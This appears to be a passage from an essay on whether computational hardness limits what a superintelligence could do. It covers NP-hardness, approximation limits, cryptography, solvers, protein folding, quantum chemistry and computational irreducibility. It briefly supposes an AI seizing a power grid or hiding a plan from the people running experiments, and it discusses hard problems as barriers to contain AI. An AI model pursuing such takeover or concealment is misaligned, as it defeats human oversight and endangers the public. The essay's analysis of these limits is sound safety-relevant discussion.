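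Theorem proving is also on Gwern's list of hard tasks. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold once argued that because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, people who can push back that boundary will always have work. By late 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, had cited an AI system that he says solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The theorems mathematicians try to prove aren't chosen to be worst cases, and a machine can outdo mathematicians without proving every theorem.

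Hard problems do exist outside textbooks, though. In a Reddit debate with gwern, lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, gave the example of working out who would win a game of Go from a random position with perfect play. Even a quantum computer the size of the galaxy might not be able to do this. Gwern replied that random Go positions don't come up naturally. Still, lazygraduatestudent thought that hard problems come up quite often, but agreed that an AI could easily beat human players without solving the game.

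Premises 2 and 3 depend on what "small" and "slightly" mean. Using the method that needs 2ⁿ steps, a person who performs one step per second can handle 11 variables in an hour, while the machine above can handle 41. The number of steps grows exponentially for both, but the machine's problem has almost four times as many variables and about a billion times as many possible answers. If one modern computer is twice as fast as another, it can handle only one more variable in the same time. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for rivals with similar resources and the same algorithm, but much less so for a human and a machine.

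### Is hardness a better guide than intelligence?

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, makes a different case for taking complexity theory seriously. Keith Adams, who was at Facebook's AI research laboratory when it began in 2013, complains that arguments about superintelligence rest on a word with no technical meaning, so nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or calculate its limits. Hardness is defined precisely, and its theorems cover every possible method, including those that only a superintelligence could devise, on any computer built on familiar principles.

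Adams proposes using computationally hard problems as barriers around AI systems, as cryptographers do against spies. He also expects AI systems to run into natural barriers, because hard problems come up often. He concedes that P ≠ NP is unproved and that he has no exact way to translate cryptography into AI safety.

He is right that arguments about superintelligence often assume unlimited computing power without saying so, but he understates how much theory there is on the other side. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence mathematically as an agent's average success across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Researchers can prove theorems about this quantity, although no one can compute it exactly and few use it in practice.

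The bigger difficulty is that a problem can be hard without being a barrier. A machine trying to seize a power grid would only need a plan that worked, not the best one. Hardness stops an agent only if approximate answers are useless or too hard to find, and the agent has no easier way to achieve its goal.

### When even approximations are hard

For some problems, good approximations are out of reach in the worst case. MAX-3SAT is the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a 3-satisfiability formula as possible. An algorithm's approximation ratio is how close its answer is guaranteed to be to the best possible one.

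Setting each variable in MAX-3SAT by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. A clause with three different variables fails only if all three have the wrong value, which happens with probability (1/2)³, or 1/8.

In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing a ratio better than 7/8 is NP-hard. He showed how to translate any problem in NP into a formula. If the answer to the original problem is "yes", some assignment satisfies every clause; otherwise, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of them, where ε can be as small as one likes. An algorithm that guaranteed a ratio better than 7/8 by any fixed amount could distinguish these two cases, and so could solve every problem in NP.

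If P ≠ NP, a superintelligence working in polynomial time can't guarantee a better ratio than the 7/8 that tossing coins achieves on average. This is a hard cap, but it concerns the worst case. Håstad's translation produces very unusual formulas, and a clever algorithm may satisfy far more than 7/8 of the clauses in others.

Other NP-hard problems differ in how closely they can be approximated. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Algorithms can get within 1 per cent of the best value, or any other chosen margin, in polynomial time. For the travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a route within a fixed multiple of the shortest length unless P = NP. So we can't infer from a problem's NP-hardness alone how much an agent loses by accepting an imperfect answer.

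### Locks that intelligence can't pick

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average. A cipher is useless if most of its keys are easy to find, even if a few are almost impossible to find. Cryptographers rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for nearly all randomly chosen inputs. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself show that one-way functions exist, because the hard cases might be too rare.

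The person who sets the key chooses the problem and can make it harder with very little effort. AES, a standard cipher, can use 128-bit keys, of which there are 2¹²⁸. A machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need about 5 trillion years on average to find the right one. A machine a million times faster would still need about 5 million years, and adding 20 bits to the key would cancel out the speedup.

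This assumes that nobody finds a method much better than trying every key. In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, estimated that factoring a number of around 125 digits would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 a team using about 1,600 volunteers' computers factored a 129-digit number in about eight months, mostly because mathematicians had found better algorithms. More intelligence could lead to more such discoveries, or it might confirm that none remain.

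In the Reddit debate, lazygraduatestudent imagined two people who throw out their computers and build simple devices, joined by a wire, that can only edit text and encrypt it with RSA. A superintelligence would then have to break RSA or get hold of one of the devices. Gwern replied that real attackers rarely try to break the encryption mathematically. They look for mistakes in the software, tamper with the hardware or listen to the keyboard. lazygraduatestudent answered that defenders would at least know what to guard. Both points are sound, and together they show that the cap is narrow. It applies only to decrypting the message, and an attacker may be able to learn what the message says another way.

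### Quantum computers

RSA was a poor choice for a cipher meant to withstand a superintelligence, because in 1994 Peter Shor found a method that would let a large quantum computer factor numbers in polynomial time. The method relies on a repeating pattern in the arithmetic of remainders, and researchers have found no comparable pattern in NP-hard problems generally. Cryptographers have since designed replacements for RSA that they believe would resist quantum computers too.

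Without such a pattern, the gain from quantum computing is much smaller. In 1996 Lov Grover showed that a quantum computer can find one marked item among N possibilities in about √N steps, while an ordinary computer needs about N/2 on average. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum method can do substantially better if it can only test candidates. This limit doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

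Grover's method searches 2ⁿ possibilities in about 2^(n/2) steps, or 1.41ⁿ. If a quantum computer performed a billion steps per second, it could handle 83 variables in an hour, compared with 41 for exhaustive search on an ordinary computer at the same speed. The ordinary algorithm for 3-satisfiability is already faster than Grover's method, at 1.31ⁿ, because it exploits the structure of the formulas. Combining the two would reduce the base to about 1.14, which is still exponential. For a cipher, doubling the key length is enough to cancel Grover's gain.

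Chemistry, Naam's main example of a hard problem, may be where quantum computers help most. Gwern suggests that a few hundred quantum bits might be enough for useful simulations. A quantum computer could simulate how a molecule changes over time, and the number of steps required would grow only polynomially with the molecule's size. Finding a molecule's lowest-energy state is harder, and theorists believe that even a quantum computer could not solve the worst cases efficiently.

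## How do solvers get good answers to problems that are hard in theory?

If P ≠ NP, no fast method can find the exact answer to every case of an NP-hard problem. Practical solvers give up on exact answers, on certainty or on covering every case. Gwern lists several ways of doing this.

One way is to accept a tiny chance of error. To test whether a large number is prime, a program can run a quick check using a random smaller number. If the large number isn't prime, at least three-quarters of the possible choices will reveal that. After 40 checks, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 1 in 4⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴, far less than the chance of a hardware fault. Randomness usually saves time, but most theorists suspect that it never turns a problem that takes exponential time into one that takes polynomial time.

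Solvers can also change the problem. A warehouse robot doesn't need to see as well as a human worker if someone puts barcodes on the floor that it can scan to find its location.

Solvers can also exploit structure in real inputs, specialise in one kind of input, or accept nearly optimal answers. The last approach has worked especially well for the travelling salesman problem.

### Proving that a route is nearly the shortest

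A solver can prove that a route is close to the shortest without knowing the shortest. Suppose each city is at the centre of a disk, and no two disks overlap. Any round trip through the cities must go from the edge of each disk to its centre and back out, so its length is at least twice the sum of the radii. For four cities at the corners of a square with 10-kilometre sides, disks of radius 5 kilometres give a lower bound of 40 kilometres. The trip around the edge of the square is 40 kilometres long, so no route can be shorter.

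Disks alone give a weak bound when the cities form clusters. If we stretch the square into a rectangle 100 kilometres long and 10 wide, the trip around the edge grows to 220 kilometres, but the disks still give a bound of 40. Any round trip must also cross the gap between the two ends at least twice. The disks leave 90 kilometres of that gap uncovered, so two crossings add 180 kilometres to the bound and raise it to 220.

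Computers find such bounds with linear programming, which chooses the best values for many quantities under simple constraints. As the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* explains, each link between two stops gets a value from 0 to 1. The values must add up to 2 for the links at each stop, and to at least 2 for the links leaving any group of stops. Every real route satisfies these rules, so the shortest solution, which may use fractions of links, can't be longer than the shortest route. The computer then adds rules that every route satisfies but the current solution breaks, which raises the bound. It can also split the problem in two, for example into routes that use a certain link and routes that don't, and find a bound for each.

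### From 49 cities to two million

In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used this approach to find the shortest route through 49 American cities. In 2006 a team solved a problem with 85,900 points, which came from chip design at Bell Laboratories. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) report in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* that the computation took over 136 years of processor time. LKH, a program that improves a route by repeatedly swapping a few links for shorter ones, had already found a route of the optimal length. The linear program gave a lower bound 0.0007 per cent below that length, and the team closed the gap by splitting the problem into cases. They also published a proof that another program can check in about 24 days.

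A more recent record shows how much easier it can be to find the best route than to prove it is the best. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes the largest problem with real road distances that anyone had solved exactly by 2025. Keld Helsgaun, who wrote LKH, found a route within 0.09 per cent of the optimum an hour after receiving the data, a difference of less than four hours on a walk of 178 days. He found the optimal route the next day, but proving that it was optimal took his colleagues until March 2025 and about 44 years of processor time.

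Nobody has found a provably optimal route for a still larger problem, a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, a tour from October 2011 is within 0.0474 per cent of the optimum, based on a lower bound from June 2007. Gwern writes that researchers had such a tour by 2007, but only the lower bound is that old. In October 2025 Yuichi Nagata set the newest record with a tour that is 44 metres shorter than the previous record and at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the optimum.

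The number of stops is a poor guide to how hard a routing problem is to solve. Finding the shortest route through 109,399 stars took about 128 days of processor time, while finding the shortest route through 49,687 British pubs took about 250 years. The University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* also reports a route through 1.33 billion stars that is at most 0.38 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

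These guarantees are much stronger than the ones complexity theorists can prove in advance for every map. In 1976 Nicos Christofides found a fast method that always produces a route at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, provided that a detour through a third city is never shorter than going direct. Researchers have since improved this guarantee only slightly. But a lower bound for a particular map can show that the route a solver has found is far closer to the shortest than the general guarantee requires.

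### What is the last fraction of a per cent worth?

The 2025 world tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, and the shortest possible tour would be at most 3,538 kilometres shorter. The difference is probably much smaller, since 14 years of new records shortened the tour by only 22 kilometres. The distances also assume the Earth is a perfect sphere, which can make an individual distance wrong by a few tenths of a per cent. As a percentage, that error is several times larger than the remaining gap, so a perfect solution might not be the shortest route on the real Earth.

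The same is true of most deliveries. For a company that spends a billion dollars a year on transport, 0.05 per cent is worth $500,000, but only if it knows its travel times that precisely.

So route planning on a fixed map does have a hard cap, and existing software is very close to it. No superintelligence could shorten the world tour by more than 0.0471 per cent. But there is little left to gain because people have already found excellent answers, whereas the argument from complexity predicts that good answers are out of reach. A smarter agent could still save much more by moving the warehouses or combining deliveries.

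Machine learning has not yet helped much with the travelling salesman problem. *Empowering Targeted Neighborhood Search via Hyper Tour for Large-Scale TSP* (2025) reports that its neural method clearly beats other neural methods, but its route through 71,009 cities was still 3.68 per cent too long. Helsgaun's program did much better on a larger instance within an hour.

### Why satisfiability solvers succeed

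Engineers use satisfiability solvers to check circuits and software. They write a formula that can be true only if the design has a fault, and the solver checks whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes it true. Nordstrom (2015) notes that solvers can handle formulas from real applications with millions of variables, often in close to linear time, but that people can construct formulas with a few hundred variables that no solver can handle.

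Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values follow. If it reaches a contradiction, it finds the combination of guesses responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination. It then backs up and continues, and the clause keeps it from repeating the mistake anywhere else in the search.

This works badly on random formulas. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) says that solvers need exponential time on random formulas with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables. For 3-satisfiability, the hardest formulas have about 4.27 clauses per variable, the ratio at which random formulas switch from nearly always having a solution to almost never having one. Proving that such a formula has no solution can become impractical at several hundred variables. Finding a solution when one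 exists can be much easier. In 2002, physicists introduced a method that solved random formulas with up to a million variables and a ratio just below 4.27.

Formulas from industry have more structure, but they aren't all easy. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, tested 766 families of formulas used to check hardware designs. Each formula asks whether a circuit can go wrong within a certain number of steps, and the researchers increased that number from 1 to 100. Solving time grew linearly in 333 families, faster than linearly but polynomially in 268, and exponentially in 148. The other 17 didn't fit any of these patterns. The researchers fitted these curves over a limited range, and they turned off some of the solver's features, so a full solver might do better.

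Their explanation is that the solver works through a formula one part at a time. In the easy families, it needs only a short summary of what it has learned from the earlier parts. In the exponential families, the summaries they sampled grew exponentially too. When they scrambled easy formulas, the summaries got longer and the solver slowed down. A companion paper, *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026), proves that formulas with short enough summaries have short proofs, which an idealised solver can find efficiently.

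A different method can sometimes remove the difficulty. Suppose a formula requires exactly one of x and y to be true, exactly one of y and z, and exactly one of x and z. If we write true as 1 and false as 0, each pair adds to 1. Adding all three equations gives 2(x + y + z) = 3, which is impossible because the left side is even. Large systems of such constraints can force a clause-learning solver to write exponentially long proofs, but simple algebra solves them in polynomial time.

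By 2026, AI systems could find some of these shortcuts themselves. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent write a solver for each of 189 families of formulas. The agent saw 80 per cent of each family, and the researchers tested the solvers on the rest to see whether it had merely memorised answers. The solvers cost about $37 each and were five times faster on average than past competition winners, counting the time needed to check their answers. On 14 per cent of families they were at least a hundred times faster. One solver detected that its formulas described placing rooks on a chessboard, and proved them impossible to satisfy by counting the rows. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning standard solvers use needs exponentially long proofs for a closely related counting problem.

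This is good evidence that more ingenuity can still bring large gains on NP-hard problems, even after decades of work by human experts. A general-purpose solver built from over a hundred prototypes of these specialists won the SAT track at the 2026 SAT Competition. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) reported that language models could improve existing solvers enough to beat that year's winners. But the specialists in Green and colleagues' study couldn't match the best of four older solvers on 36 per cent of families.

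### Protein folding and a failed inference

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape determined largely by their order. In a simplified model, the chain is a string of beads on a grid, and the best fold puts as many water-repelling beads as possible next to each other. In 1998 researchers proved that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard. Naam argued that most interesting problems get harder very quickly as they grow, and he included "some important scenarios of protein folding" among the exponentially difficult ones.

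In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered a competition to predict protein structures that the organisers knew from laboratory work but the competitors did not. Its median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins.

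The theorem is still true, but it covers every possible chain, and living things use a very unusual selection of them. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Yet many real proteins fold in less than a second. If a protein's sequence were a worst case, the molecule would get stuck, and the organism would have a useless or harmful clump. Evolution has mostly removed such sequences, but some dangers remain, such as prions, which are misfolded proteins that cause others to misfold.

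Evolution also provides evidence about a protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may do less harm when the other changes to match. Comparing related proteins from many species shows which positions tend to change together, and these probably touch. AlphaFold 2 combined this evidence with patterns learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over decades. It was much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

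AlphaFold's success shows that Naam's inference was unsafe, because predicting the folds of the chains biologists cared about was much easier than finding the best fold of an arbitrary chain. But AlphaFold depended on a huge amount of laboratory data, so its success doesn't show that intelligence alone could have solved the problem.

In 2026, predictions are still weakest for proteins with little of this evidence and for those without a single shape. Some proteins have long stretches with no fixed shape, and others switch between two shapes, of which the software often predicts only one. Predictions are also less reliable for the effects of single mutations and for how antibodies attach to their targets. The final shape also doesn't show how the protein moves or how quickly it folds.

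### Where exact chemistry is still too expensive

Exact quantum chemistry is a better example of a problem that is still hard in practice. The exact description of a molecule's electrons, called its wavefunction, needs a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. If we divide space into a grid with 10 points in each direction, one electron needs 10³ numbers and N electrons need 10³ᴺ. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the elements in table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Storing their wavefunction this way would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

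Density functional theory avoids this by working with the overall density of electrons, which needs only one number for each point in space. In principle this can give exact energies, but the formula contains a term that nobody knows exactly. Chemists were still trying to improve their approximations to it in 2022, according to Quanta Magazine. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that a fast way to compute the exact formula for every system would also solve problems that theorists believe are hard even for quantum computers.

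The table compares the main choices, where N is roughly the number of electrons. The GW method describes the interactions between electrons in more detail than simple density functional theory does. The CCSD(T) version of coupled cluster is the usual standard for accurate energies of small molecules.

| Method | Cost grows as | Extra size from a million-fold faster machine | Typical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
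| Simple density functional theory | N³ | 100 times larger | Band gaps often too small by half or more |
| GW | N⁴ | 32 times larger | Band gaps often within about 10 per cent |
| Coupled cluster, CCSD(T) | N⁷ | 7 times larger | Energies within about 1 kilocalorie per mole for well-behaved molecules |
| Exact wavefunction on a grid | 10³ᴺ | 2 more electrons | Exact, apart from the coarseness of the grid |

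In a 2023 essay, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal used these computing demands to argue that a superintelligence would face severe limits. He asked how long it would take to predict the band gap of any new material to within 1 per cent. The band gap is the range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, and it determines the colour of an LED, for example. He concluded that no practical method could make such a prediction. Even the best version of GW he considered was off by 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide, although that comparison dated from 2006.

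He also showed how quickly even polynomial running times become impractical. Suppose a supercomputer takes one minute to run the simple method on 100 electrons and 100 minutes to run GW. For 10,000 electrons, the simple method would take about two years and GW about 19,000 years.

At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes the reaction's predicted speed tenfold. Common versions of density functional theory are often off by several kilocalories per mole, so the speeds they predict can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. They are still useful for screening, because a quick simulation can rule out 90 per cent of the candidate materials and leave the rest for more accurate methods or the laboratory.

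Critics of titotal's essay replied that a superintelligence might find much better approximations, as AlphaFold did for proteins. He answered that success on one problem doesn't show that another is equally easy. He is right, and chemists who want a completely new material can't rely on evolution to have selected one that is easy to model. But molecules also have structure that approximations can exploit. Electrons are affected mostly by their near neighbours, and since the 2010s chemists have used this to make the computing time for coupled cluster calculations grow close to linearly with molecule size for many large molecules, with small additional errors. These methods work less well when many electrons are strongly linked, as in some metal compounds.

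So far, machine learning has sped up these calculations more than it has improved their accuracy. In 2025 Meta and its partners released over 100 million density functional calculations for training neural networks, which can estimate similar results thousands of times faster. But those networks also reproduce the errors in the original calculations. The same year, Microsoft researchers presented Skala, a learned approximation to the unknown term in density functional theory. It was trained on more accurate calculations, and had an average error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms. That is a gain in accuracy, but it doesn't show that Skala is as accurate for large or unusual materials. A later review of the field by titotal, who works in it, is titled *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*.

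Even an exact method would not predict the properties of a particular lump of silicon unless someone knew its impurities and temperature. Measuring those properties may be easier. titotal accepts that experiments can replace impossible calculations, but points out that they take time, can go wrong and may reveal a plan that an AI wants to keep secret. So computational hardness can slow an agent down even if it doesn't stop the agent.

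### Is complexity still a fair rule of thumb?

Some defenders of complexity theory accept all these exceptions but think that a problem's complexity class is still useful evidence of how hard it is in practice. Sorting a list of n items takes about n log n steps, and it is easy in practice. Exact simulation of quantum systems, which seems to take exponential time on ordinary computers, is hard in practice too. They add that complexity results are better evidence when they cover typical inputs and approximate answers.

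This rule of thumb is a reasonable starting point. Someone who knows only that a problem is NP-hard should expect more trouble than with sorting, and the 148 exponential families in the hardware study show that such trouble can occur. But a problem's complexity class can overstate or understate how hard it is in practice. The Korean pub crawl was NP-hard and took three months to solve exactly, while GW takes only polynomial time but would need millennia for 10,000 electrons. Details such as how much structure the inputs have and how much error the user can tolerate should quickly outweigh the rule of thumb.

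## Does computational irreducibility rule out shortcuts?

Practical solvers do well on hard problems because real inputs usually have structure that a good method can exploit. Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes have no such structure, so the only way to find the outcome is to work through every step. If he is right, a cleverer predictor has no advantage on these processes unless it also computes faster.

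### Rule 30 by hand

Wolfram developed the idea by studying cellular automata. The simplest kind starts with a row of cells, each either 1 or 0, and produces a new row below it. Each new cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. These three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives the new cell for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers a rule by reading its eight results as a binary number. Rule 30 is 00011110:

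| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single 1, the first few rows are:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 110010001 |

The middle cell at step 2, for example, is 0 because the three cells above it are 111. The first ten cells of the middle column are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the column has kept looking random as far as anyone has run it. Wolfram's software has used it to generate random numbers. The obvious way to find the middle cell at step n is to work out about n²/2 earlier cells.

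### Wolfram's claim

In 1985 Wolfram suggested that many physical systems are computationally irreducible. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, he wrote that predicting such a system takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself".

Wolfram bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which implies that all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple are equivalent in the computations they can do (*Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, 2023). A brain or a computer could systematically jump ahead of such a system only if it computed in some more powerful way, and according to the principle, nothing does.

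This obstacle differs from chaos because it remains even when the starting state is known exactly. A chaotic system can still have a shortcut. The logistic map with r = 4 is chaotic, but if its starting value is sin²θ, its value after n steps is exactly sin²(2ⁿθ). The formula skips the steps in between, although the forecaster needs one more binary digit of θ for each extra step. With Rule 30, the forecaster knows the starting state exactly but has no such formula.

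In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram doubts that chaos is a real limit and suspects it only seems like one because people haven't analysed every part of the system. He thinks irreducibility is closer to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions unanswered.

### What mathematicians have proved

Some computations provably have no large shortcut. Suppose a predictor could compute what any program would print after t steps, using far fewer than t steps itself. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and prints something different from the prediction. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no such predictor can exist. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published a precise version of this argument in 1965.

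The argument applies to any system that is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation from the right starting state. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, another of the 256 rules, is universal. Its rows contain small patterns that move across a regular background, and Cook arranged them so that their collisions performed the computation. Therefore, no single method can predict Rule 110 for every starting row with much less work than is needed for the computations Rule 110 can imitate.

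In 1990 Cristopher Moore proved that simple mechanical systems can be universal too, including a single particle moving in three dimensions. The digits of the particle's position act as the computer's memory, and its motion shifts and changes them. Whether the particle ever enters a certain region can then depend on whether a program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so even someone who knew the particle's starting position exactly could not always work out whether it would enter the region.

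A real particle could not behave like this for long. If its position in a box one metre across were accurate to the width of an atom, each coordinate would hold only about 33 binary digits, whereas Turing's theorem requires unlimited memory.

Turing's theorem also rules out only a single method that works in every case. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, points out that scientists could still have many methods, each correct for a broad range of cases. The theorem also concerns behavior over unlimited time, so anyone can still find out what Rule 110 does in its first million steps by running it.

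There is also evidence that parallel computers can't get around irreducibility. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. So if enormous numbers of processors could cut the time for t steps to some fixed power of the logarithm of t, they could achieve similar savings on every problem in P. Most theorists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible. The result also does not rule out smaller savings, such as doing a million steps' work in the time of a thousand.

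### Is Rule 30 irreducible?

By 2019, nobody had proved that Rule 30 is irreducible. That year Wolfram offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle whether finding the nth cell of its middle column takes at least about n steps of work, and another $10,000 for settling whether the column ever starts to repeat. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld wrote in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that, to their knowledge, Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules anyone had proved irreducible.

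A process can look random without being computationally irreducible. The cellular automaton Rule 90 sets a cell to 1 if exactly one of its left and right neighbours was 1 in the previous row. From a random starting row, it produces patterns that look random. But after 2ᵏ steps, each cell depends on only two cells in the starting row, those 2ᵏ places to its left and right, and is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Anyone can therefore compute step 1,048,576 (2²⁰) directly from the starting row, with one operation per cell.

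Wolfram knows about such exceptions and claims only that most of the complex-looking rules are irreducible. That claim and the Principle of Computational Equivalence are conjectures, supported mainly by experiments in which people looked for shortcuts and found none. Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that researchers have proved very few cellular automata to be universal, and that applying the principle to nature also requires assuming that natural processes work like cellular automata.

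### What counts as a shortcut?

Irreducibility is also hard to define precisely. Tabatabaei Ghomi shows why with bacteria that each divide in two every generation. A program that adds one for every dividing bacterium needs about a billion additions to reach generation 30. A program that doubles the total each generation needs 30 steps, and one that calculates 2³⁰ by repeated squaring needs seven multiplications. The doubling program is a huge shortcut even though it still goes through every generation, so irreducibility can't be defined only as having no formula for the nth step.

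Defining irreducibility as the need to repeat exactly the same steps doesn't work either. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that a program might reach the answer through slightly different steps, which shouldn't count as a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, therefore call a process irreducible if every program that finds its nth state must follow approximately the same path as a simulation. They define "approximately" mathematically and prove that no program can compute the nth state of such a process faster than simulating it.

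This makes the idea precise but doesn't establish which real processes are irreducible. Whether a process is irreducible may also depend on how someone describes the problem, according to work by Reisinger and colleagues cited in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013).

### Running ahead of the system

Irreducibility limits how far a simulation can reduce the number of steps. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) acknowledges that a faster computer can still perform every step sooner. If a process takes one step per second and a computer can simulate a billion steps per second, one second of computing can forecast the process almost 32 years ahead.

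Irreducibility also allows moderate savings. For Rule 30, any 24 neighbouring cells determine what the middle 8 will be eight steps later. A programmer can compute the results for all 2²⁴ (about 17 million) possibilities once and store them in a table. Each lookup replaces 64 cell updates. A table covering 16 steps would replace 256 updates per lookup but would need about 280 trillion entries, so more memory keeps helping, but by less and less.

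Extra speed helps much more here than in an exhaustive search. The direct method takes about n²/2 updates to find the middle cell at step n, so a machine a million times faster can reach a step a thousand times later in the same time. The same speedup adds only 20 variables to an exhaustive search.

A process can seem irreducible to everyone who lacks one piece of information. Ron Rivest's 1999 time-lock puzzle, for example, required squaring a number about 80 trillion times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number at each step. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help much. Rivest expected the puzzle to take 35 years, allowing for faster hardware. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years. Rivest could have found the answer almost immediately because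 he knew the prime factors of the large number, which provide a shortcut.

### Simple laws for complicated systems

Some systems have too many parts for even a very fast computer to simulate individually. A cubic metre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, which together undergo roughly 10³⁵ collisions per second. A computer that handled a billion billion collisions per second would take about three billion years to simulate one second. Coarse-graining avoids this calculation. *Prediction* (2010) argues that physics works despite irreducibility because physicists ask only for approximate answers.

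Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether the same approach works for cellular automata. They describe their method most fully in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, which followed in 2006:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. For every possible group of three neighbouring blocks, run the rule for N steps and record what happens to the middle block.
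3. Sort the possible blocks into a smaller number of types, ignoring the differences within each type.
4. Check whether the types of three neighbouring blocks always determine the type of the middle block N steps later. If they do, the types follow a rule of their own. If not, try another way of sorting the blocks.

The new rule has to be exactly right for every starting row. The approximation lies only in the detail that the types leave out.

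The number of ways to sort blocks into two types grows very fast with block size, from 14 for blocks of two cells to 65,534 for blocks of four. Israeli and Goldenfeld still coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They failed on the other 16, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. They suspect they failed only because they lacked the computing power to try larger blocks.

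Rule 146, which produces complicated patterns that look random, was one of Israeli and Goldenfeld's successes. They divided its rows into blocks of three cells, and counted a block as black if all three cells were black and white otherwise. The blocks then follow Rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A black region therefore loses one block at each end in every round of three steps. We can calculate that a region 1,001 blocks wide disappears after exactly 501 rounds, without simulating the rounds in between.

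### How can the large scale be simpler?

Coarse-graining can discard two kinds of detail. Some details stop affecting the system after a few steps, so ignoring them does no harm. Others keep affecting it forever, but only in ways that the coarse description leaves out. In Rule 146, for example, changing one cell can alter the fine pattern over an ever wider area without changing which blocks are entirely black.

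Israeli and Goldenfeld also give a more general explanation. A table of what happens to large blocks is very long, but a short program can generate it by running the original rule, so the table must be highly regular. For blocks of four cells, the table takes 16,384 bits, while the original rule takes only 8. With blocks of two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarse-grain about a third of the 256 rules. When they tried random rules with as many states per cell as a two-cell block has, only about one in 16 million could be coarse-grained.

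They could not prove that this regularity makes coarse-graining possible, but in their experiments rules with shorter descriptions were easier to coarse-grain. They conclude that nearly every cellular automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because some coarse descriptions are almost useless. In Rule 110, the sequence 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If we call 01010 black and every other block of five cells white, the blocks follow a simple law: every block becomes white and stays white. This prediction about a universal computer is correct, but it gives no information about what the computer is computing.

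Even the law for Rule 146 gives little information about most starting rows. In a random row, a block of three cells is entirely black with probability 1/8. For it to be entirely black after one round, it and both neighbouring blocks must start entirely black, which has probability 1/512. After two rounds, the probability is about 1 in 33,000. The coarse description soon shows an almost entirely white row, while the individual cells continue to form a complicated pattern.

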